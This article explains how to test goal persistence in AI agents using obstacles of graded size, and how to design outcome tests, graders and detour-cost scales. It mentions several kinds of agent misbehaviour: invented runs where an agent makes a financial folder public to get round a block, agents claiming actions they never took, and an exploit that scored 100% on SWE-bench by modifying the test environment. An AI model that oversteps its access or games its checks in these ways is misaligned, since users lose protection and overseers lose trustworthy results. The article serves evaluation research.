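# Graded obstacles and recovery scores in tests of goal persistence in AI agents

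## What a graded obstacle tests

Goal persistence means continuing to work towards the same result after something blocks the intended route or makes it harder. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. An agent that pursues a result can look identical to one that runs through a fixed sequence of actions until something gets in the way. To tell them apart, an experimenter lets the agent start a task, puts an obstacle in its path and checks whether it reaches the same result by another route. A graded test repeats this with obstacles of several sizes.

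### The fixed end and the varying means

William James illustrated the idea in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go around its edge. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it. James also described air bubbles that rise through water into an upturned jar and stay lodged beneath its bottom, while a frog in the jar searches about, swims back down and comes out under the rim. He called the behavior of Romeo and the frog "the fixed end, the varying means" and took it as the criterion of mentality.

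The jar is a good experiment for two reasons. Its rim is open throughout, so the bubbles do not fail for lack of an exit. The frog also has to swim away from the air to reach it, which something that only moves upwards never does.

Physiologists of the time were already running such tests on damaged animals. James reported that a headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot, and that if that foot is amputated, the frog often uses the left one. Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere trigger mechanism would only have waved the stump in the air, which the frogs also sometimes do. Goltz found that frogs without cerebral hemispheres could often still escape from under a glass bell. James described these arguments without endorsing their conclusions.

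Biologists now apply the criterion to things much simpler than frogs. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) take their definition of intelligence from James and argue that the best way to detect agency is "via perturbational experiments", or by disturbing the system. Flatworms exposed to barium lose their heads and then grow new ones that tolerate it. Newt cells whose size is abnormal because they have an abnormal number of chromosome sets still build a body of the right size and shape. In *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026) add the examples of salamander limbs, which regrow from wherever they are cut, and tadpoles with scrambled faces, which rearrange themselves into normal frogs.

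None of these cases comes with a number attached. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, supplied two. Persistence, in their narrower sense, is how much more often a thing moves towards its goal than chance would produce:

$$P = \frac{G/N - R}{1 - R}$$

Here *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that bring the thing closer to its goal, and *R* is the share that would do so if it moved at random. For *E. coli* bacteria in a channel with more chemical attractant at one end, *R* is 0.5, and *P* was around 0.04 along most of the channel. So roughly 52% of the bacteria's half-second moves were towards the end with more attractant. This bias is very slight for a textbook case of goal-directed behaviour, and Lee and McShea accordingly treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, with no cut-off.

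Their other measure, plasticity, is closer to a graded obstacle test. They plot the length of a system's path against its starting distance from the goal, fit a line, and divide 1 by the slope. A perfect navigator has a slope of 1. Calculating the slope requires at least two different starting distances.

A high score on such measures need not imply a mind. Levin and Resnik attribute persistence and plasticity to a thermostat, though not to a lump of granite. Researchers can test AI agents with the same procedure, by disturbing them and checking whether they still reach the goal.

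### Agents, runs and perturbations

Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a bounded loop to achieve goals. The model only reads and writes text, in units called tokens, each a word or a piece of one. A surrounding program, the harness, gives the model an instruction and a list of tools. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a request to an outside program to do something such as run a search, upload a file or make a booking. The harness executes the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the conversation so far and writes its next step. The conversation serves as its short-term memory, so an error message from one call can affect the next.

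A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to stop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) calls this a "trial" and defines its outcome as the final state of the environment. For a flight-booking task, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent reports. The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so experimenters count successes over many runs.

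The standard agent in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, runs until the model calls a submit tool, according to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* page. The experimenter can also cap the run. UK AISI's *setting limits* page gives an example with a cap of about 500,000 tokens, which the software checks whenever it calls the model. The reference page *inspect_ai.util* describes a cap on turns, where one turn is one output from the model, and a separate cap on messages of every kind. "Step limit" can mean any of these caps or a cap on tool calls, and an obstacle that lengthens the route uses up each one at a different rate.

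If the model stops calling tools in the Inspect agent, the harness prompts it to continue, or to submit if it thinks it has finished. An optional setting also scores the answer and lets the model try again if it is wrong. Some of the persistence in such a run therefore comes from the harness. Anthropic notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together, which is important to remember when testing persistence.

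A perturbation is a change that the experimenter makes to the task, its environment or what the agent is shown, usually partway through a run. A baseline run is a run of the same task without the change. *Resilience for Goal-Based Agents* (Leaf, Adams and colleagues, 2023) sorts perturbations by how they affect the set of possible paths. An ablation removes paths, as when a road closes or a robot loses a sensor. An addition opens new ones. A distortion leaves the same paths possible but changes their probabilities, and a shift mixes several such changes. A transformation changes the goal itself, so it can't test whether an agent keeps the old one. Blocking an agent's upload tool is an ablation, while making the tool fail on every third call is nearer to a distortion.

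It also matters when the agent meets the obstacle. It can plan around an obstacle it sees before starting, but by halfway it already has a plan under way, and perhaps half-finished work that fits only that plan.

### Why one obstacle says little

Suppose the obstacle is an upload that fails once and works the second time. A few lines of code that retry any failed call can get past it without a language model or anything worth calling a goal, so a 100% success rate against it is compatible with almost any account of how the agent works.

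At the other extreme, no agent passes. Leaf and colleagues simulated a robot in a maze with two exits and a door that might open onto another route. They call the perturbation catastrophic when both exits are blocked and the door stays shut, because no algorithm can then reach the goal. Total failure in that case is due to the maze rather than the algorithm. Anthropic similarly advises that when a frontier model fails every one of many runs, the task is most often broken.

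An experimenter can also make a task impossible by accident. If the best route takes 10 steps and the limit is 15, an obstacle that lengthens the best route to 16 steps puts the goal out of reach, even though there is still a way round.

Between these extremes, the choice of obstacle can decide the result. Leaf and colleagues gave their robot two algorithms in turn, each with ten memory slots. One plans the shortest path, and the other explores, using its slots to keep track of junctions. If only one exit is blocked, whichever it is, both algorithms get out, so an experimenter who tried only single blocks would have recorded a tie. If both exits are blocked and the door is open, the planner never finds the way out, while the explorer gets out in 31 steps.

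An experiment with language models led to the same lesson. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had models write code for a list of small sub-tasks and forced the opening characters of a model's answer at the start of one. For the sub-task of counting words that start with a vowel, an "aligned" opening was `len(`, which suits one way of writing the code. An "easy" obstacle was `0 +`, which a programmer could ignore. A "hard" one was `len(w)`, which is wrong for the task but can still be corrected, for example by multiplying it by zero and continuing. A second language model then judged whether the code did what was intended.

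Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct adapted in about 97% of aligned cases, 63% of easy ones and 15% of hard ones. It would have looked almost perfectly persistent if tested only with the aligned opening, and nearly incapable of persistence if tested only with the hard one. Across all seven models, scores ranged from 89% to 97% on aligned cases, 35% to 66% on easy ones and 8% to 21% on hard ones, so the easy obstacle separated the models most. The order of the models also depended on the size of the obstacle. The Qwen coder scored higher than Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on easy obstacles (63% to 57%) but lower on hard ones (15% to 21%). These gaps are small, so the reversal should not carry much weight, but a single obstacle could not have revealed it.

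After `0 +`, the Qwen coder often failed by writing `0j`, a complex number unrelated to any sub-task, and then often took up the next sub-task on the following line. In some of these cases, a probe of the model's internal activity could still read out the correct sub-task at the point where the code went wrong, which looks more like a failure to act on a goal than a loss of the goal. These were small or older models working without written reasoning, and the researchers judged only the code immediately after the obstacle. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a current agent would do with time to think and a chance to correct itself.

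Testing several obstacle sizes also shows how performance declines as difficulty increases. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, into grid mazes of five sizes and six wall densities. They ran it ten times on each of ten mazes per combination, limiting each run to 1.5 times the length of the maze's shortest path. The share of moves that were optimal fell steadily as maze size and wall density increased. Rotating or mirroring a maze, which leaves its difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference. The walls were visible from the start, so the experiment tests navigation under graded difficulty, not recovery. Arghal and colleagues also warn that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than a missing goal, so a decline in performance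 does not by itself show which is the cause.

### Returning to a state and reaching one

"Recovery" usually means going back to how things were. That suits what Leaf and colleagues call a maintenance goal, where the system has to keep something in a desired state. A thermostat has a maintenance goal, and so does an agent that has to keep a website running. After a disturbance, the experimenter can measure how far performance drops and how long it takes to return to its old level.

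An achievement goal is different, because the desired state does not exist yet. Leaf and colleagues describe a vehicle that is driving home from a delivery when it meets a boulder across the road. It leaves the road, drops its empty containers to get up a slope, and later lets air out of its tyres to escape from sand. It never returns to its earlier condition, and it has no reason to. What matters is whether it gets home. Their definition of resilience follows this reasoning. An agent running algorithm *X* is resilient to a perturbation *δ* if

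$$P(G = \text{true} \mid s_0, \delta;\ t, X) \ge \theta$$

The formula means that the agent, starting from state *s*₀ with the perturbation in place, achieves the goal *G* within time *t* with a probability of at least *θ*. It does not include the old route or the old level of performance. The definition also applies to only one goal and one perturbation, so an agent can be resilient to a closed road but not to a noisy sensor.

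Most tasks that people give to AI agents are achievement goals, and for these, recovery has to mean reaching the outcome by some acceptable route. Returning to the original plan may be the opposite of recovery, as when an agent calls a dead upload link for the twentieth time. "Acceptable" has to be defined carefully. For example, the vehicle's discarded containers do no harm if the goal was only to get home, and the outcome test (the rule fixed in advance for deciding what counts as the original goal) has to specify that.

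### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, an agent must put a signed report in the finance team's folder. The best route takes 6 tool calls. In some runs, the experimenter blocks that route partway through. The three sizes of block leave best routes of 8, 12 or 18 calls.

A perturbation's magnitude, or dose, is its size on a stated scale. Here, the magnitude is the length of the best remaining route minus the length of the best original one. The agent makes 100 runs at each magnitude.

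| Invented example | Best route (tool calls) | Detour cost | Successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No block | 6 | 0 | 90 |
| Small block | 8 | 2 | 86 |
| Medium block | 12 | 6 | 74 |
| Large block | 18 | 12 | 45 |

Success falls as the detour grows. Before anyone reads this as a measurement of goal persistence, there are a number of things to ask.

- What counted as success? An unsigned report in the right folder might pass under one rule and fail under another.
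- Did every run at a blocked level actually meet the block, or did some fail earlier or happen to take another route?
- Is 86 lower than 90 for any reason other than chance?
- Ten runs failed with nothing in their way. How should the other three counts allow for that?
- Is a detour of 12 calls simply twice a detour of 6, or does it also demand something different in kind, such as a tool that the agent handles badly?
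- How many calls did the 45 successful runs at the top level use: 18, or 60?
- What happened in the other 55? The agent may have dropped the task, kept trying without the skill to finish, or hit a step limit. It may also have stopped and told the user about the block, which could have been the right thing to do.
- At what detour cost does success fall by half, and half of what: of 100, or of the 90 that succeed unblocked?
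- If the agent had faced an 18-call task from the outset, with no block at all, would it have done any better than 45?

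## Deciding what counts as the same outcome

The exact wording of the outcome test may hardly matter when there is no obstacle, because successful runs tend to end in similar states. An obstacle pushes agents onto other routes, which can lead to different end states, and the experimenter has to decide which of these still count as the same outcome.

In the invented example, the agent has to put a signed report in the finance team's folder. Suppose the 100 runs at detour cost 12 end in five ways.

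| Invented example: how the run ended | Runs | Exact state | Right file in folder | Team can open the right file | Team can open it, no unauthorised changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent put the right file in the folder and changed nothing else | 45 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Agent emailed the right file to the team | 15 | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Agent uploaded an old version | 10 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
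| Agent uploaded the right file but made the folder public | 10 | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Agent reported the block and stopped | 20 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| **Runs that pass** | | **45** | **55** | **70** | **60** |

The 45 successes given earlier for the large block came from the exact-state test. The same runs score 70 under another reasonable rule. A sloppy check for only a file with the right name would pass 65, including the ten old versions.

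Experimenters should fix the rule for what counts as the same outcome before the first run. If they read the runs first, even honest experimenters can get almost any answer. Whether emailing the report looks resourceful or like a dodge depends on whether they expect the agent to persist. Unusual endings are also more common with larger obstacles, so choosing the rule late can change the shape of the curve as well as its height.

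Setting the rule early also guards against uneven checking. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which describes a set of tasks where coding agents revive old software, reports 28 defects in the graders, the programs that apply the outcome tests. At least 24 of these caused the grader to reject correct work, and in all but one case the researchers first blamed the model. Someone who re-examines only the surprising failures will find errors like these and raise the score, but will leave the undeserved passes in. If a rule turns out to be broken after the runs, the fair remedy is to correct it and rescore every run at every magnitude, including the baseline runs, which is possible only if the experimenter saved the final states.

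### Matching a reference path

One simple rule compares the agent's tool calls with a reference sequence. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured both the path and the result, and the two measures differed widely.

Their agents plan parts of a trip, such as where to stay or eat. An agent can use single-step tools or composite tools that bundle several steps, and every tool has a price. The researchers redraw the prices for each task, then calculate the cheapest sequence of tool calls by simulation and use it as the reference. The exact match ratio is the share of tasks on which the agent's calls are identical to that sequence. The task completion ratio is the share on which it returns the one correct answer, whatever calls it made.

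| Model, with no obstacle | Task length | Returned the correct answer | Matched the reference path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 82.94% | 17.32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 85.30% | 5.25% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 92.11% | 95.52% |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 91.60% | 74.79% |

Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2025, completed about 83% of the five-step tasks but matched the reference path on only 17%, so it got the right answer by another route on at least 65% of them. On longer tasks, its match rate fell by more than two thirds, while its completion rate stayed about the same.

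GPT-5's results on the five-step tasks show the opposite error. Its match rate was higher than its completion rate, so on at least 3% of tasks it made exactly the expected calls but failed to return the right answer.

Qian and colleagues reasonably use exact match to test whether agents choose the cheapest plan. It doesn't work as a test of persistence, because the obstacle is meant to block the reference path. In the invented example, a rule requiring the original six calls would fail all 100 runs when the detour adds 12 calls. Updating the reference to the best remaining route, which takes 18 calls, would still fail an agent that reached the goal in 19. That rule would measure efficiency, which should be scored separately.

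### Checking the final state

The alternative is to ignore the route and inspect what the run left behind. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, gives this idea a formal version. A task has four parts:

$$(d,\ S_0,\ \mathcal{T},\ v), \qquad v: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{S} \to \{0, 1\}$$

Here *d* is the description, *S*₀ is the initial state of the environment, 𝒯 is the set of tools, and *v* is a verifier, a function that takes two states and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A run that ends in state *S*f succeeds if *v*(*S*f, *S*₀) = 1, regardless of which tool calls the agent made.

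Now suppose that the experimenter perturbs the task and a second run ends in a different state, *S*′f. Gupta usually requires that

$$v(S_f, S_0) = v(S'_f, S_0)$$

This equation also holds when both runs fail. A persistence test requires both sides to equal 1, so two runs reach the same outcome if both satisfy the verifier. Their final states can otherwise differ in any way.

Gupta's check for a flight booking requires the reservation for a particular flight to have the status "confirmed" and to be for the expected passenger. An agent can search, lose a held seat and search again without affecting the verdict. But the check would also pass an agent that booked the same passenger on two other flights. Comparing the final reservations with the initial ones would catch the extra bookings, which is a good reason to give the verifier both states.

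The fixed flight number would also make an obstacle experiment impossible to pass if the obstacle is that this flight sells out. An agent would fail even if it found an equally good flight leaving an hour later.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that a state check accept every state a successful agent could reach, and that it also cover the parts of the environment the task shouldn't touch. These recommendations are in tension. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes how τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, grades its airline tasks. The grader computes a hash of the whole database, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes, and compares it with the hash from a reference run. This check catches every stray edit, but it also fails an agent for a harmless difference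 in one record, just as it would for booking the wrong flight.

A state check also has to read the actual state rather than infer it from the transcript. According to the same audit, MedAgentBench, in which agents work with medical records, has 150 tasks that call for an action. In all of them, the grader judges the agent's changes from the transcript without reading the record to see whether they took effect. On a server that works properly, the request and its effect may match. But in many obstacle experiments, the experimenter deliberately makes a tool fail, so the agent can request a change that never happens. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes graders automatically, therefore gives the state precedence over the transcript wherever both bear on a requirement, because an agent can easily write that it has cancelled a booking without having done so.

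### Checking the goal behind the state

A final state is often a means to something else. Emailing a report to the team serves the same purpose as putting it in the finance folder if the folder is just where the team reads its reports, but not if auditors inspect the folder every quarter. The instruction to put the report in the folder doesn't specify the purpose, so an experimenter who wants to test whether the agent achieved it should write it into the task. Otherwise the agent may pursue a different goal from the one the test measures.

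The obstacle must then not change that goal. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) have a language model edit one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions. A second model checks that only the declared part changed, the agent still has the same goal, at least one route still leads to the expected outcome, and the task still runs. Numbers, dates, names, output requirements and the expected final state must keep their meaning. If an edit makes a different answer correct, the checker must reject it. For most edits, Xu and colleagues keep the benchmark's original grader, which looks at the final answer or state, so they have no reference paths to rewrite.

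Edits that remove information need one more step. In one task, the agent has to work out how much value an acquisition adds to the company making it:

$$(17.1 - 4.5) \times 466 = 5{,}871.6 \text{ million dollars}$$

The buyer trades at a multiple of 17.1 and pays a multiple of 4.5 for a target with earnings of 466. The edit deletes the 17.1 from a plan in the earlier conversation. The correct answer stays the same, but the adapted evaluation requires the agent to ask for the missing figure, which a simulated user supplies if asked. In the run that Xu and colleagues trace, the agent didn't ask. It multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported the purchase price, 2,097.0.

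The missing figure also appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. An agent that looked it up there would have recovered just as well as one that asked for it, so both should pass a persistence test. Requiring the agent to ask would partly bring back path matching.

*AgentPerturb* uses a language model to judge whether an edit preserves the goal, which can be hard to decide. One of its illustrative edits changes the code branch named in the user's request from "main" to "release". This looks more like a new goal than an obstacle, because an agent that follows the edited request will put its work in the wrong place and can't know that unless something else in the task mentions the main branch.

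A change in the user's preferences is a clearer case. Qian and colleagues include it among their four kinds of blocking event, alongside banned tools, changed prices and removed composite tools. Suppose the user asks for a lively neighbourhood and then, halfway through, for a quiet one. The agent should switch, even though this means dropping the original result, because it would fail the user by persisting. Leaf and colleagues would call this a transformation. A preference change tests how well an agent updates its goal, so including it in a persistence score would combine two nearly opposite abilities.

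One could reply that the real goal was always a neighbourhood the user would like. That is coherent, but the test's designers have to define the outcome that way from the start. If the description is vague enough, almost any change of goal counts as a change of means. The mid-task corrections in *ReliabilityBench* raise the same difficulty. Correcting a typing error does not change which meeting the user wants, but correcting the date does.

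### Constraints on side effects

A test of the purpose accepts many final states, some of which the user would hate. The remedy is to add a second condition to the verifier:

$$v(S_f, S_0) = g(S_f) \times c(S_f, S_0)$$

In the invented example, *g* is 1 if the team can open the right file, and *c* is 1 if the agent made no unauthorised changes. Seventy runs meet the first condition, and sixty meet both.

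The experimenter can write *c* as a list of forbidden changes or as a list of permitted ones. A forbidden list will miss any change nobody thought of, which is a serious weakness when the obstacle is meant to draw out unusual routes. A permitted list is safer but closer to the exact-state test. A workable compromise is to forbid changes to whole categories, such as access permissions and other people's files, and allow all other changes.

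Some violations leave no trace in the final state. An agent could make the folder public, upload the file and then restore the old permissions. Zhang and colleagues point out that a refund may require the customer's confirmation beforehand, which can be checked only in the conversation. Checking such constraints requires a log of the run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes procedure-aware evaluation, which checks whether the agent followed the intended procedure. For a persistence test, the check should cover only the steps that every acceptable route must include.

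### People and models as judges

Some outcomes are too open-ended for a fixed rule to check. If the agent's task is to explain a delay to a customer, a judge has to read the explanation. Matching words is unreliable because "not refunded" contains "refunded". Many benchmarks therefore use a language model as the judge.

Zhang and colleagues tested the judge that scores all 500 tasks in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool-using agents. When they gave it the same input twice at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible, its verdict changed on 72 tasks. It rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. The judge's instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, but it failed numbers 4% off on 100 tasks and passed numbers 6% off on 40. Errors of this size could easily hide the difference between 90 and 86 successes in the invented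 example.

A judge's verdict also depends on what the judge is shown. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) used Codex and Claude to audit runs by computer-use agents. Removing the screenshots flipped 12 of Codex's verdicts and 13 of Claude's, and both judges then caught fewer grader errors. Experimenters should also hide the size of the obstacle from human and model judges, who might otherwise grade an agent more leniently for facing a larger one.

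Zhu and colleagues recommend a pilot study of a model judge's accuracy and consistency. Raw agreement with human verdicts can mislead, so Zhang and colleagues, who compare automatically written graders with official ones, use Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*o is the observed rate of agreement and *p*e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side gives a pass. Lee and McShea apply the same correction to the movements of bacteria. If 60 of 100 runs should pass, a judge that passes all of them will be right 60% of the time, but its kappa will be 0.

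A fixed rule always scores the same run the same way, which can make it look more trustworthy than it is. As *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues, this consistency is no evidence that the rule measures the right thing.

### Errors that bend the curve

The best-known grader error is passing agents that do nothing. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returns empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. It passed 38% of them, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, so the correct final database for those tasks is the same as the starting one.

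The successor, τ²-bench, has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues examined 146 of its airline and banking tasks and found 24 where a run that does nothing passes the database comparison, which is the grader's only check in 23 of them. In another 33 tasks, the empty run fails but at least one near-miss passes, such as a solution with one step missing. The remaining 89 tasks passed all of the study's checks.

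In a persistence experiment, a grader that is too lenient hides the effect under study. If larger obstacles make agents give up, and the grader passes those runs, the success rate will look steady as the obstacle grows. A grader that is too strict can create a false effect. Larger detours produce more unusual endings, and the grader rejects more of them, so the agent seems to lose its goal when it has only changed its method. Experimenters therefore can't assume that grader errors affect all obstacle sizes equally and cancel out.

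*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* found that 15.3% of the audited "fail" verdicts across five benchmarks were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In most of these cases the grader had rejected an acceptable result, and the rest came from broken tasks. In WebArena, which matches answers, 21.7% of the audited failures were wrong rejections. In WorkArena, which checks the state with a program, the audit found no errors in 24 verdicts, though a sample that small is compatible with an error rate above 10%. Checking the state does not guarantee correct verdicts, since OSWorld also does this and 17.5% of its audited "fail" verdicts were wrong.

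That audit covered only failures, so it couldn't find undeserved passes. Zhang and colleagues looked for errors in both directions and found that official graders are more often too lenient than too strict. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, 27 of the 82 tasks they audited had a confirmed error. One grader gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to an "unknown customer".

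Zhang and colleagues test a grader by feeding it results whose correctness they already know. For the invented example, with the purpose-and-constraint test, the set might be:

- the signed report in the folder, which must pass;
- the untouched starting state, which must fail;
- near-misses, such as an unsigned copy or last month's version, which must fail;
- an acceptable alternative, such as the signed report in an email to the team, which must pass;
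- the signed report in a folder that anyone can open, which must fail.

They also remove one condition from the grader at a time and see whether any verdict changes. If removing the signature check changes nothing, the set contains no report that fails only because it is unsigned. The grader must pass all these tests, but passing shows only that it can separate the cases somebody thought of.

The experimenter has to decide what counts as the same outcome at every obstacle magnitude. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out that correctness in agent benchmarks depends on the instructions, reference programs, graders and environment working together. An obstacle changes one of these and can stop the others from working correctly. If it renames a folder, for example, a grader that looks under the old name will fail every run with that obstacle.

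These tests are still needed when a coding agent writes the grader. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, graders that *Veritas* produced with the model GLM-5.2 accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The grader should also run somewhere the agent can't reach. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified without solving any tasks, because the tests ran in an environment the agent could modify.

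### How close is close enough

So far every outcome has been either a pass or a fail, but some tasks give partial credit. APEX-Agents, one of the two benchmarks that Xu and colleagues use, scores professional work such as financial analysis from 0 to 1. An experimenter would have to choose a cut-off score to decide whether an agent recovered.

Biologists faced this problem with tadpoles. In 2012, Vandenberg and colleagues disrupted a proton pump in frog embryos, which gave the tadpoles malformed faces with organs out of place. Some of the defects later corrected themselves. The review *Bioelectric networks* describes the organs as moving along new paths, over different distances, to form a normal face. The researchers measured how the shapes of the faces changed over time to establish that they had become more normal.

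In *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019) compared treated tadpoles with untreated ones at the same stage of development. They measured the ratio of the eye's two axes and the angles that the nostrils and mouth corners make with the midline of the head, none of which depend on head size. In tadpoles exposed to the drug thioridazine, the average nostril angle was more than 10° from normal at first and less than 3° from normal a few stages later. Not every defect corrected itself. The researchers also stained the cartilage and scored it as normal, moderate or severe, and at every stage at least 90% of the tadpoles exposed to another drug, ICI 118,551, scored as severe.

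The standard for the eye and angle measurements was a group of normal animals, which varied among themselves. Agent experiments can use successful baseline runs in the same way. The experimenter can measure how much the final states of those runs vary and use that to set the tolerance before starting any blocked runs.

The tolerance should be in the units of the outcome. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, count a group as corrected once it no longer differs significantly from the controls. A small or noisy sample can pass this test easily, and animals that are nearly normal can fail it. Tadpoles that Pinet and colleagues exposed to alcohol had nostril angles within 5° of normal throughout. The left nostril angle didn't differ significantly from normal at the early stage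 but did at the later one, only because variation within the groups had shrunk. A tolerance of 5° from the normal average would have given the same result both times.

The choice of measure matters as much as the tolerance. In another treated group, the left eye regained a normal shape but stayed too small, so it passes a test of shape but not one of size. Similarly, a report can be in the right folder but have the wrong permissions.

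### Which test suits a claim about persistence

James's criterion was that the end stays fixed while the means vary. The exact-state test fixes some of the means too, so it undercounts persistence if the folder was only a convenient place to leave the report. The criterion "the team can open the right file" suits the claim better, provided the task told the agent that this was the goal. If the instruction mentioned only the folder, the 15 emails are a substitute that the user never agreed to. The experimenter should then require the right file in the folder and keep the ban on unauthorised changes, which brings the count back to 45.

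The ten runs that made the folder public are hard to classify. The agent kept working after the block and delivered the report, so in the plain sense it persisted, but it also exposed a financial document to anyone who looked. Grouping these runs with the ten old versions would hide the persistence, and counting them as ordinary successes would reward the breach. When the purpose is explicit, the best main figure is 60, counting only runs that reached the goal by an acceptable route, with the ten breaches reported separately. Those ten are the most interesting runs in the experiment for someone studying whether agents overstep their authority when blocked.

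In 20 runs, the agent reported the block and stopped. These runs fail every version of the test, although a justified stop may deserve credit in a separate score.

The experimenter must apply the same test to every block size and to the baseline. The earlier counts of 90, 86 and 74 came from the exact-state test. Comparing 60 with that baseline of 90 would suggest that the large block reduced the agent's successes by a third, when the reduction under the exact-state test is half. Some of the unblocked runs that failed the exact-state test may also have ended in an email to the team. If so, counting them as successes would raise the baseline above 90.

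## Choosing and scaling the size of the obstacle

After settling the outcome test, the experimenter has to decide how big the obstacles should be and what unit to measure them in. The unit affects how sharply success appears to fall as the obstacles grow. If success barely changes between sizes 1 and 2 and then drops steeply at size 3, the agent may have reached a limit, or the step from 2 to 3 may be much bigger than the step from 1 to 2.

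Experimenters have varied the length or price of the remaining route, the number of blocked routes, the density of walls in a maze, the chance that a tool call fails, the age of the information shown, and the amount of distracting text. The length of the remaining route is the easiest of these to interpret, because a program can calculate it before any agent runs.

### Computing detour cost

In symbols, the detour cost is:

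$$D = d'(s, g) - d(s, g)$$

Here *s* is the agent's position when it meets the obstacle, *g* is the goal, *d* is the shortest distance from *s* to *g* without the obstacle, and *d*′ is the shortest distance with it.

In an invented example, an agent moves through a grid 7 squares wide and 9 high, going one square up, down, left or right with each move. It starts in the bottom left corner, and the goal is in the bottom right corner. With nothing in the way, the shortest route takes 6 moves. The experimenter then builds a wall upwards from the bottom of the middle column.

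A breadth-first search finds the new distance. Write 0 in the agent's square, 1 in every open square next to it, 2 in every empty open square next to a 1, and so on until the goal has a number. With a wall two squares high, the bottom three rows look like this:

```
 2   3   4   5   6   7   8
 1   2   3   #   7   8   9
 0   1   2   #   8   9  10
```

The goal's number is 10, so the wall has added 4 moves. Taller walls give the rest of the scale.

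| Invented grid: wall height | Shortest route | Detour cost | Limit of 1.5 times the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 | 21 |
| 8 | 22 | 16 | 33 |

The last column uses the step limit from the maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues. This limit increases with the length of the route, so no wall accidentally makes the goal unreachable, but it also allows 11 wasted moves at the tallest wall and only 5 at the shortest.

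In this grid, the wall adds the same number of moves from any square to its left in the bottom row, because the agent can climb in any column. But in a corridor, if the way round starts back at the entrance, each square the agent has already walked adds two moves to the detour, one to walk back and one to make up the lost progress. The search therefore has to start from where the agent meets the obstacle.

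For an agent that uses tools, the squares become states of the task and the moves become tool calls. If calls have different prices, the route with the fewest calls may not be the cheapest, so breadth-first search is replaced by Dijkstra's algorithm, which always extends the cheapest route found so far. Qian and colleagues run it on a map of their travel-planning tools, then run it again from the agent's current state after each block.

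The calculation overestimates the extra work a detour takes if the list of routes omits a shortcut available to the agent. *OrchestraBench* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of arithmetic steps and made a tool call fail. The agent worked out the answer itself and recovered in all 30 runs. A search over the tools alone would have missed that route.

A detour that adds 16 moves is twice as long as one that adds 8, but it need not reduce success by twice as much. If every move has a 2% chance of ruining the run, success will be about 89% on the open 6-move route and 82%, 75% and 64% with the three walls, which add 4, 8 and 16 moves. Success therefore declines even if the agent has no breaking point. Four extra moves are also a larger proportional increase on a 6-move route than on a 60-move one, so it helps to report the original route length alongside the detour.

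### Scales with uneven steps

A price rise is a less suitable scale than detour cost because the agent can avoid part of the rise by switching routes. Suppose the cheapest route costs 100 and the next cheapest 110. Raising the price of the cheapest route by 5 adds 5 to the cost of reaching the goal, but raising it by 50 adds only 10, because the agent can switch. Agents may also find it hard to act on small price differences. Qian and colleagues set the price of each composite tool at the sum of its parts plus random noise. When they increased the noise, which spread the prices of rival plans further apart, the models generally found the cheapest plan more often.

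The share of blocked routes is even more uneven. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 327 retail tasks and a search function for finding tools among 1,665. It blocked 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the routes to each answer, and the hardest of these conditions left one route open, or occasionally two. All four models tested this way did worse as the share rose. GPT-5.4's score fell from 51.9% with no blocks to around 30% with one route left.

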